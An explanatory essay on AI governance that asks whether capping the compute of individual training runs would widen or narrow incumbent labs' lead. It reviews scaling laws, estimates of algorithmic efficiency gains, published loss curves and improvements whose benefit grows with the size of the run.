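# Algorithmic progress at a fixed training budget, and whether it favors incumbent AI labs

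## What a cap on training runs fixes and what it leaves free

A per-run cap limits the computation a developer may use to train one AI model. It does not limit how many runs a developer carries out, how many chips it owns or how many people it employs. Proponents want such caps because they fear that ever larger runs will produce dangerous systems. They propose limiting computation because anyone with access to the chips can count it, whereas nobody can reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do. Better algorithms and data would still make each permitted run more productive, so developers would compete on efficiency instead of size. It is unclear whether this would favor the companies already ahead.

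No global cap is in force as of December 2026. The most detailed proposal is a full draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI. In the July 2026 conference version, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still wrote that the political will for such a treaty did not exist. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also treats an agreement as something governments have yet to make, and asks when they should relax it. All 193 UN member states met in Geneva in July 2026 for a dialogue on AI governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and a second session follows in May 2027.

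European Union law sets a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations, but this does not cap training runs. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model passes the threshold may continue training but must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

### Counting a training run

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its parameters are the strengths of the connections between them. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters. In a training run, a program repeatedly shows the model examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The amount of computation in a run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one addition or multiplication.

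The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate the total, C. A developer can work from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out the adjustment. Or the developer can work from the hardware:

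C = N × L × H × U

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times each chip's peak speed, times the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice.

An illustrative cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow a model with 100 billion parameters to train on about 17 trillion tokens, according to the first formula. According to the second, the cap equals about 5.6 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed, or 10,000 chips for a little over three weeks.

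### From compute to loss

Most of that computation has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and sees the other techniques as mostly harnessing the intelligence that results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides post-training, which comes afterward, into further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones.

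Pretraining loss measures how badly the pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

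Loss falls with training compute in a fairly regular way, and the simplest scaling law that describes the fall is

L = L₀ + k·C^(−γ)

No amount of compute brings the loss below L₀, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss that compute can reduce, and k and γ are constants that researchers fit to data. The exponent γ is small, so even a large increase in compute reduces this loss only modestly. If γ were 0.1, ten times the compute would remove about a fifth of the reducible loss, and halving that loss would take about a thousand times the compute.

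### Effective compute

Now suppose that someone finds a better method: a new network design, say, or a better filter for the training text. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains the usual way to put a number on it. Draw a curve of capability against training compute. The better method shifts the curve to the left, because the developer now needs less compute for any given level. If a result that used to take 4 × 10^24 FLOP now takes 10^24, the method has a compute-equivalent gain of four. A developer that keeps its old budget instead gets the model that would once have taken four times as much. Effective compute is therefore

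E = A × C

where C is the actual compute of the run and A is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 for some baseline method. In the scaling law, A × C takes the place of C. "Algorithmic" is a slightly misleading word here, since A also includes gains from better data. And a single value of A assumes that an improvement is worth the same factor at every scale, which some important ones are not.

Consider two invented developers. Before the cap the leader trains with ten times the follower's compute, and its methods are four times as efficient.

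| | A | C before the cap | A × C before | C at the cap | A × C at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4 | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Follower | 1 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Ratio | 4 | 10 | 40 | 1 | 4 |

Once every developer trains at the cap, C cancels and the lead is the ratio of their values of A. The cap therefore immediately removes the factor of ten and leaves the factor of four. After that, the lead depends on whose A grows faster. If the leader doubles its efficiency every year and the follower quadruples its own, the two are level after two years. If both triple theirs, the ratio stays at four.

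This arithmetic holds only if the follower can afford a full-sized run and the leader cannot rely on models it trained before the cap. The second condition is doubtful. In their commentary on the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had used more than their proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP. Their draft allows those models to stay in use but bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any of them. Without such a rule, an incumbent could keep improving a model that no newcomer may legally build.

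### What the cap does not touch

A per-run cap doesn't limit how many smaller experiments developers can run, and they find better methods largely through those experiments. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP, and the leader's chips can deliver 10^27 FLOP in a year while the follower's can deliver 2 × 10^25. After one final run each at the cap, the follower has enough compute left for 1,000 trial runs of 10^22 FLOP, and the leader has enough for 99,000.

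Developers would also remain free to hire more researchers, buy or collect better data, and use their own AI models as research assistants, all of which can raise A.

Compute that a model uses when it answers a question can improve the answer without changing A. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they have more compute for those steps. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs. A developer with many chips could therefore offer better answers than a rival with fewer, even if both models came from equally efficient training runs of the same size.

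### What counts toward the total

A model's training compute depends partly on what counts as training. Suppose a developer wants to spend 3 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model writes. If a cap of 10^25 covers everything, half the allowance remains for pretraining. If it covers only pretraining, the developer can pretrain with the full 10^25 and then add as much reinforcement learning as its chips allow. In that case C is no longer equal across developers, because a richer one can use extra compute that the cap doesn't count. An outsider who looked only at the official figure would mistake that developer's better results for superior efficiency.

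*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that developers could still make large gains under a limit on pretraining. Lorica also relays a warning from Anthropic that such a limit would give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning harder.

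Existing texts differ on which activities they cover. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses on pretraining and says that an agreement might later have to cover post-training or the running of models. The 2025 draft treaty's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention the generation of synthetic data.

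The European Commission has the broadest definition of training compute. Under its guidelines, a developer counts pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of any synthetic data that is not public. This includes discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 and trains on the best ten counts all 100. It need not count exploratory experiments, evaluations, or the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs it uses to train another model, a technique called distillation. If a cap copied the exemption for teachers, a developer could train one model at the limit, use it to teach a second at the limit, and declare only one run's worth of pretraining for the second. The Commission wrote these rules to decide which developers must submit documentation and run safety tests, so it had less reason to worry about such chains than the drafters of a cap would.

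### Two expectations

Some reasoning suggests that the incumbents' lead would widen under a cap. The cap equalizes one input, and the incumbents have more of nearly all the others, including chips for experiments, experienced researchers, private data, and strong in-house models that can help with the research. Each of these raises A, and a higher A yields a better model, which can then help more with research. The cap might even give incumbents more compute for research, since it frees chips that would have gone into a run of 10^26 FLOP. For the lead to widen, though, the extra resources must keep improving efficiency, and the results must stay inside the company for long enough to matter.

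There are also reasons to expect labs to converge under a cap. Without one, a leader whose methods leak can stay ahead by training a bigger model, and the cap rules that out. Copying an idea is usually easier than discovering it, and Epoch AI notes that where innovations are easy to replicate, a second lab catches up shortly after the first one's breakthrough. Followers can also learn from finished models. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who used distillation to fine-tune highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. They add that distillation needs an existing teacher model and so cannot directly advance the frontier. It therefore helps a follower catch up more than overtake. And if the remaining improvements get harder to find, the leader slows down while the follower can still adopt known ones.

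### Three meanings of "lead"

A lead can be a ratio of efficiency, a delay in time or a gap in capability, and these can move in opposite directions.

The ratio is A for the leader divided by A for the follower, four in the example above. The delay is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position. Scher and colleagues use this sense when they write that a pause by the United States alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The delay in years equals the logarithm of the ratio divided by the logarithm of the follower's yearly growth factor. If the follower triples its efficiency each year, a ratio of four is a delay of about 15 months. If progress slows to a factor of 1.5 a year, the same ratio is a delay of almost three and a half years. If the follower instead stays 15 months behind throughout, the ratio shrinks from 4 to about 1.7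 after the slowdown, which is convergence by the ratio but no change in the delay.

A gap in capability is a difference in what the models can do, whether measured by loss, test scores or the tasks they complete. Under the simple scaling law, with γ again at 0.1, the gap in loss shrinks by more than a third if both developers multiply their efficiency by 100 and the ratio stays at four. The gap's importance may not shrink by the same proportion, because a customer who wants a working program cares whether the model can write it, and a small difference in loss may decide that.

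The time a given gap represents depends on the field's pace of progress, which can change abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the losses OpenAI published for its models, all measured on the same unseen sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A rival whose loss was 0.05 higher would have been more than two years behind at the old pace and about four months behind at the new one. OpenAI was free to enlarge its training runs throughout, so neither rate is a forecast of the pace under a cap.

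## How fast the same training compute yields better models

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency, A, by comparing models from different years, because it can't be measured from a finished model alone. They can either fix a level of performance and measure how much less compute later developers need to reach it, or fix the compute and measure how much better later models are. Both methods would give the same answer if every improvement worked equally well everywhere, but published estimates of the yearly gain range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold.

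The best-known early measurement held performance fixed and tracked the compute needed to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times less compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a scaling law in which efficiency improves over time to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains between just over fivefold and 1.8-fold.

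Such a fit is hard to interpret because later models had both better methods and far more compute, so either could explain much of the improvement. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds that developers don't choose their compute at random. If labs with unusually good unpublished methods are also more willing to pay for large runs, the fit attributes too much of their low loss to compute and understates algorithmic progress. The bias could also go the other way, if labs with poor methods make up for them with more chips. More data of the same kind would not remove either error.

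An experiment can measure progress at a fixed training budget because the researcher sets the compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on every pairing, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With 10^19 FLOP per model, the gains from data and model design multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, with data contributing more. But these runs used a millionth of the compute allowed under a 10^25 FLOP cap, and only published methods, so the result leaves out improvements that help only in large runs and any that the leading labs kept to themselves.

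### One scale for many tests

Pretraining loss leaves out post-training. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, include it, but most of them are useful for only a year or two before the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by fitting 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to one formula:

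score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores on a particular benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models with no benchmarks in common still get capability numbers on the same scale, because other models have scores on benchmarks from both sets. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

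To get from capability to efficiency, they assume

capability = s × ln(C) + q

where C is training compute, s is the gain from more compute with unchanged methods, and q is the quality of the methods. (In the notation of effective compute, q = s × ln A.) They estimated s from three generations of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, because within each generation Meta used the same recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models q then rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

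The full range is 1 to 50. Each Llama generation supplied only four models, and s is in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in s cause large errors in the estimated gain. The Llama 2 models give s = 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give s = 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. Their central estimate also rises to ninefold if they track the models with the highest q instead of the most capable ones, evidently because some record-setting models got their results more from large budgets than from better methods.

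### Why catching up is faster

A more direct way to measure catch-up progress doesn't require estimating s. It starts with the models that have reached a given capability score and keeps only those that used less training compute than every earlier model in the group. A line through the remaining models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, shows how fast the training compute needed to reach that score is falling.

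One analyst estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score fell for models released from 2023 to 2025, using public compute estimates and an average of ten benchmarks. The analyst fitted a trend line for each score. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average of the lines, weighted by the analyst's judgment, gives about 60-fold. Both figures are uncertain, because the rates for individual scores range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year and some lines pass through only two or three models. The analyst's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

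Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make this pace more plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth as much training compute, and did better on the tests. A tenfold saving in that time works out to about 40-fold a year.

When the analyst removed Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 from the data, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. One critic had blamed the high numbers on these two models, whose developers were commonly thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous budgets. When such a model is the first to reach a score, the next one to match it appears to show a large efficiency gain. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached Grok 3's level about a week later with far less estimated compute, though nobody had found a tenfold efficiency gain in that week. The critic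 withdrew the claim after the analyst's test.

Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned later models to these particular benchmarks, and some test questions may have leaked into the training text. Many later models also reason at length before they answer, which uses more compute and offsets part of the saving in training. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold over the following year, which is not far from the analyst's 20-fold. Ho and colleagues tried much the same method in an appendix and got estimates of 2- to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but they considered the method unreliable.

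Large compute savings also appear when models are compared by loss, which is harder to tune for than a benchmark. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the startup Magic matched the loss of the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute.

It makes sense that the second developer to reach a given level of performance needs less compute than the first. The follower can copy methods, train on the leader's outputs, and benefit from knowing that the result is possible. Their goals may also differ, since a lab at the frontier usually wants the best model it can get and uses compute freely, while a follower may aim for a small, cheap model from the start.

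A leading lab has nobody to copy, and its efficiency gains are also harder to measure. A direct measurement would require training a model with last year's methods until it matched this year's best, then comparing the compute each used. No lab is going to pay for that run, so researchers extrapolate from smaller ones.

The difference affects how long a lead lasts. If a leader is four times as efficient as a follower, a follower that triples its efficiency each year reaches the leader's current efficiency in about 15 months, while one that improves 20-fold each year takes less than six. But the follower cannot sustain the 20-fold rate after it catches up, because it then has to find new methods itself.

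### What the labs' loss curves show

The broader estimates for language models rest largely on published results and rough figures for training compute. In November 2026, OpenAI released internal data on the pretraining loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. Pachocki acknowledged that the release would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with later models below 0.8. The fall was very uneven. As the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, points out, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onward.

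Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data and placed the break in February 2026. Since then loss has fallen about seven times faster than before. Depending on the fit, the multiple could be from four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

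In the simple scaling law, the yearly fall in loss is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the growth in effective compute, so a sevenfold steeper fall implies that the new yearly growth factor is the old one raised to the seventh power. Effective compute also includes the size of the run, so the steeper fall does not mean that algorithmic progress became seven times faster. Whether the implied growth is plausible depends largely on how fast OpenAI's effective compute was growing before 2026. If it had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow about 2,200-fold a year, which is hard to believe. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold, the new rate would be about 17-fold, and a run four times as large with methods four times as efficient would nearly account for that.

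They may have been very slow. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then used chips it already had for several larger runs in quick succession. gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations must improve on. It fits the arithmetic well. It would also make the 2026 slope a poor guide to progress under a cap, since the backlog would run out and the cap would forbid the larger runs.

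Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's record as confirmation that pretraining still has room to improve. That seems right, but we can't tell from the record how much of the improvement would have come without more compute.

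Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each token covers more text, it is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even when the model is no worse. An uncorrected change could have hidden some progress around 2024, though it would not explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. The blog doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample was small.

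On December 4 Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's account of a company making up for lost time. The two labs measured loss on different data, so the curves can't be used to tell which has the better pretrained model.

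### Gains that loss misses

OpenAI's models improved substantially during the years when their loss hardly moved. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* lists an index score of 128 for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1, released that December, scored 142.7, according to Epoch AI. This 14.7-point gain in seven months equals about two and a half years of progress at the six points a year typical of non-reasoning models, and the loss record shows no comparable step.

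The main change between models such as GPT-4o and o3 was large-scale reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that Kaplan also says this training brought large gains on Epoch's index but almost no change in loss. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training improved models about as much as using ten times the training compute would, with a range from 1 to 100 times.

If OpenAI's loss began falling seven times faster in 2026, the capability indices should have started rising faster too, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a break at that point. A METR note of December 5 offers a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. Both indices let a model write at length, so either ability can raise its score. OpenAI's models could have gained mainly from making better use of longer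 outputs in 2024 and 2025, and more from better pretraining in 2026, with their scores rising at a steady rate throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports.

The lack of acceleration on one capability measure supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI examined four measures and found that progress accelerated on three of them around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits.

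Reasoning training may have been a single large step that each lab took at a different time. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, nostalgebraist observes that the slope of OpenAI's trend on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute the second change to AI coding agents that speed up research. nostalgebraist asks whether it happened just because Anthropic began large-scale reasoning training a year later. If so, a yearly average that includes this step overstates the progress a lab could expect afterward.

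### What a fixed budget would leave

Only some of these figures describe what happens when training compute stays the same.

| Measurement | Result | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7-fold a year | Falls, for equal accuracy |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, text | About 3-fold a year | Varies; the fit adjusts for it |
| Patel and Han, small runs | About 1.9-fold a year | Equal, by design |
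| Ho and colleagues, many benchmarks | About 6-fold a year | Varies; the fit adjusts for it |
| Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold a year | Falls, for an equal score |
| OpenAI's loss since early 2026 | Falling about 7 times faster | Free to rise |
| Anthropic's loss in 2026 | Falling somewhat faster | Free to rise |
| GPT-4o to o1 | About 15 index points | Reinforcement learning adds to it |

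For a developer training at the cap, the most useful number is the capability it would gain each year without a larger run. Ho and colleagues estimate this gain at about 0.3 units on their scale, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. That is roughly the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. The frontier as a whole advanced by 0.55 units a year, so on the central estimate a little more than half of the progress would have continued with training compute frozen. The yearly gain is also less sensitive to the choice of slope than the efficiency factor from the same data. Switching from the Llama 2 slope to the Llama 3.1 slope raises the gain from 0.26 to 0.40, while the efficiency factor rises from 4 to 20.

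But this estimate comes from years when no lab faced a compute cap. Labs had growing amounts of compute for experiments and could test their ideas in ever larger runs. The data also include the arrival of reasoning models, which use more compute on each answer.

OpenAI has already come close to working within a fixed budget. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5, about as much as the whole frontier normally gained in a year.

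## Why some improvements need larger training runs

Most estimates of yearly efficiency gains come from a period when developers were enlarging their training runs, by about fourfold a year among notable models. Some methods save a larger fraction of compute in larger runs, so their measured gain rises each year as runs grow, even if nobody invents anything new. That increase would end if training runs were capped at a fixed size. The old rate of progress could continue under a cap if better methods saved the same fraction of compute in every run.

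### A gain that depends on the size of the run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C), instead of a single number. If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with

C′ = C / f(C)

If a method's f is four at every scale, the method needs a quarter of the compute at both 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP. If f grows with scale, the method might save a tenth of the compute in a small run and nine-tenths in a very large one.

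The simple scaling law tells us when each case arises. Suppose the reducible loss is k₁·C^(−γ₁) with the old method and k₂·C^(−γ₂) with the new one, and L₀ is the same for both. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

f(C) = (k₁/k₂)^(1/γ₂) × C^(1 − γ₁/γ₂)

If the two methods have equal exponents, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. For example, if γ is 0.1 for both, a new method that lowers k by 10% has a gain of about 2.9 at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, its loss falls faster as C grows, and f(C) keeps rising. Such a method can be worse than the old one in small runs, because k₂ may be larger than k₁.

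### Two changes behind most of the measured gain

Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They started with ablations, experiments in which they replaced one modern component with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. On a model with 3.6 million parameters, most components gave small gains. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from a better way of rescaling the signals inside the network. A newer optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold. Changes to the schedule that sets the size of each adjustment made less than 5% difference.

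The gains also overlap. The individual gains, including the one from switching from an older type of network called an LSTM to an early Transformer, multiply to 21.7, but the modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. For four changes made since the Transformer appeared in 2017, the individual gains multiply to 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine might run worse there than it did in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much engines have improved.

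Adding rough published figures for better data, better tokenizers and one further change in network design brings the total gain to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold. The researchers therefore trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million to test whether some gains grow with scale.

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look back directly at every earlier token in its window. The fitted scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. Extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gives a gain of about 77 times. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier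 work traced the Transformer's steeper improvement to its use of long contexts.

With these exponents, the formula raises C to the power 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. A cap would limit the Transformer's own run, though, and the gain grows faster when measured against that run, about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. A Transformer without the post-2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, close enough to 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues treat the gains from those components as the same at every scale.

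The other large change concerns how developers divide a training budget between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and co-authors advised putting most of any increase into the model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 the team that trained the Chinchilla model found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2-fold each. The earlier rule was wrong partly because it was based on tests of small models. It does little harm at that scale, but its split gets further from the best one as the budget grows. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, switching to the Chinchilla rule improves compute efficiency about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22, and roughly 45-fold at 10^25.

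They then combine these gains for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and everything else 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. The first two make up 88% of this on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. The combined factor is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000.

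This rests on a very long extrapolation. By the usual formula for training compute, the largest test runs used around 10^17 FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude less than the runs whose results they are used to explain. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, though the two transitions would still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

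The 88% is also a share of only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. They did not test the effect of data, which contributed a factor of 12 in Patel and Han's small runs, compared with 3.7 for model design. And two cases are a small sample. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a LessWrong post about the study, concedes this but replies that no other software improvement has been nearly as large.

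### How common such gains are

Other researchers have found gains that rise with scale, and some that fall.

| Improvement | Gain in smaller runs | Gain in larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Adding layers during training | 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP | 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP (projected) |
| Muon, a newer optimizer | 1.4 at 100 million parameters | 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Three "compute-independent" methods combined | 3.5 at 50 million parameters | 1.8 at 110 million parameters |

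The first row comes from Chen and colleagues, who start with a shallow network and deepen it partway through training. They present their result as a challenge to the conventional view that changes in network design don't affect the exponent, but they agree that constant gains are more common. Their largest model, at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, matched the predicted curve with a gain of 1.8. The figure for 10^25 FLOP is a projection across almost four more orders of magnitude.

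The Muon figures come from an earlier experiment discussed in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). Chen and colleagues cite other work in which Muon had a gain of about 1.4 at every scale, as long as researchers tuned the training settings correctly for each model size. Poor tuning can therefore make a constant gain look like a shrinking one. It could just as easily exaggerate a growing gain, which is another reason for caution about the LSTM.

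The last row is from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). They divide improvements into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. From published results, they estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. They class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent improvements they reviewed have much smaller gains, about 1.7 each for the two that reduce FLOP. They still conclude that models would keep improving if compute were frozen.

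The paper's experiments only weakly support the classification. Two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger one at about the baseline, so neither produced a real gain at either size. The larger model's recorded losses were lower with both methods than without them, which is hard to reconcile with reported gains just below one. The combined gain of the compute-independent methods fell by half from the smaller model to the larger. With only two model sizes, about a factor of two apart, the experiments can't establish much of a trend in either direction.

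Mixture of experts may be the most important case for current models. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant twofold gain because they could not test it properly on tiny models. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ in size, but in both the gain grows with compute. If both are right about that growth, scale-dependent changes account for more than 88% of past progress.

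Nobody has a comparable curve for reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks the benefits probably grow with scale, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before a developer can reward its successes, and because small models seem to stop improving at a lower level. It also calls the evidence inconclusive. The benefits of data filtering, by contrast, may shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped in small runs but helped less as compute grew, until it was better not to filter at all. A cap would leave developers at a scale where filtering still helped.

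### What happens to the rate when runs stop growing

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that if a developer adopted a mixture-of-experts Transformer and then only increased the size of its training runs, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer would stay at twice the Transformer's level. The 63% annual gain would come entirely from larger runs, even though it looks like rapid algorithmic progress, so it would fall to zero if run size were capped.

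Forethought used an earlier version of the same study to estimate that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have risen 155-fold if every run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. That is about 3.5-fold a year compared with 1.9-fold. Almost all of the lower figure comes from the switch to Transformers, so without another invention of that size, the rate at a fixed run size would be much lower still.

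The level of the cap determines how much past rates overstate future ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain over roughly the same decade was perhaps 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP, compared with 3,360-fold for the runs of 2023. A developer capped at 10^25 FLOP would keep the benefits that Transformers and the Chinchilla rule already give at that scale, but would lose the further increase in those benefits that each larger run used to bring. Ho and colleagues estimate that a fixed budget would yield about 0.3 capability units a year, but this assumes that better methods help equally at every budget. If better methods also raise the return on extra compute, the yearly gain would differ between a cap of 10^23 and a cap of 10^25.

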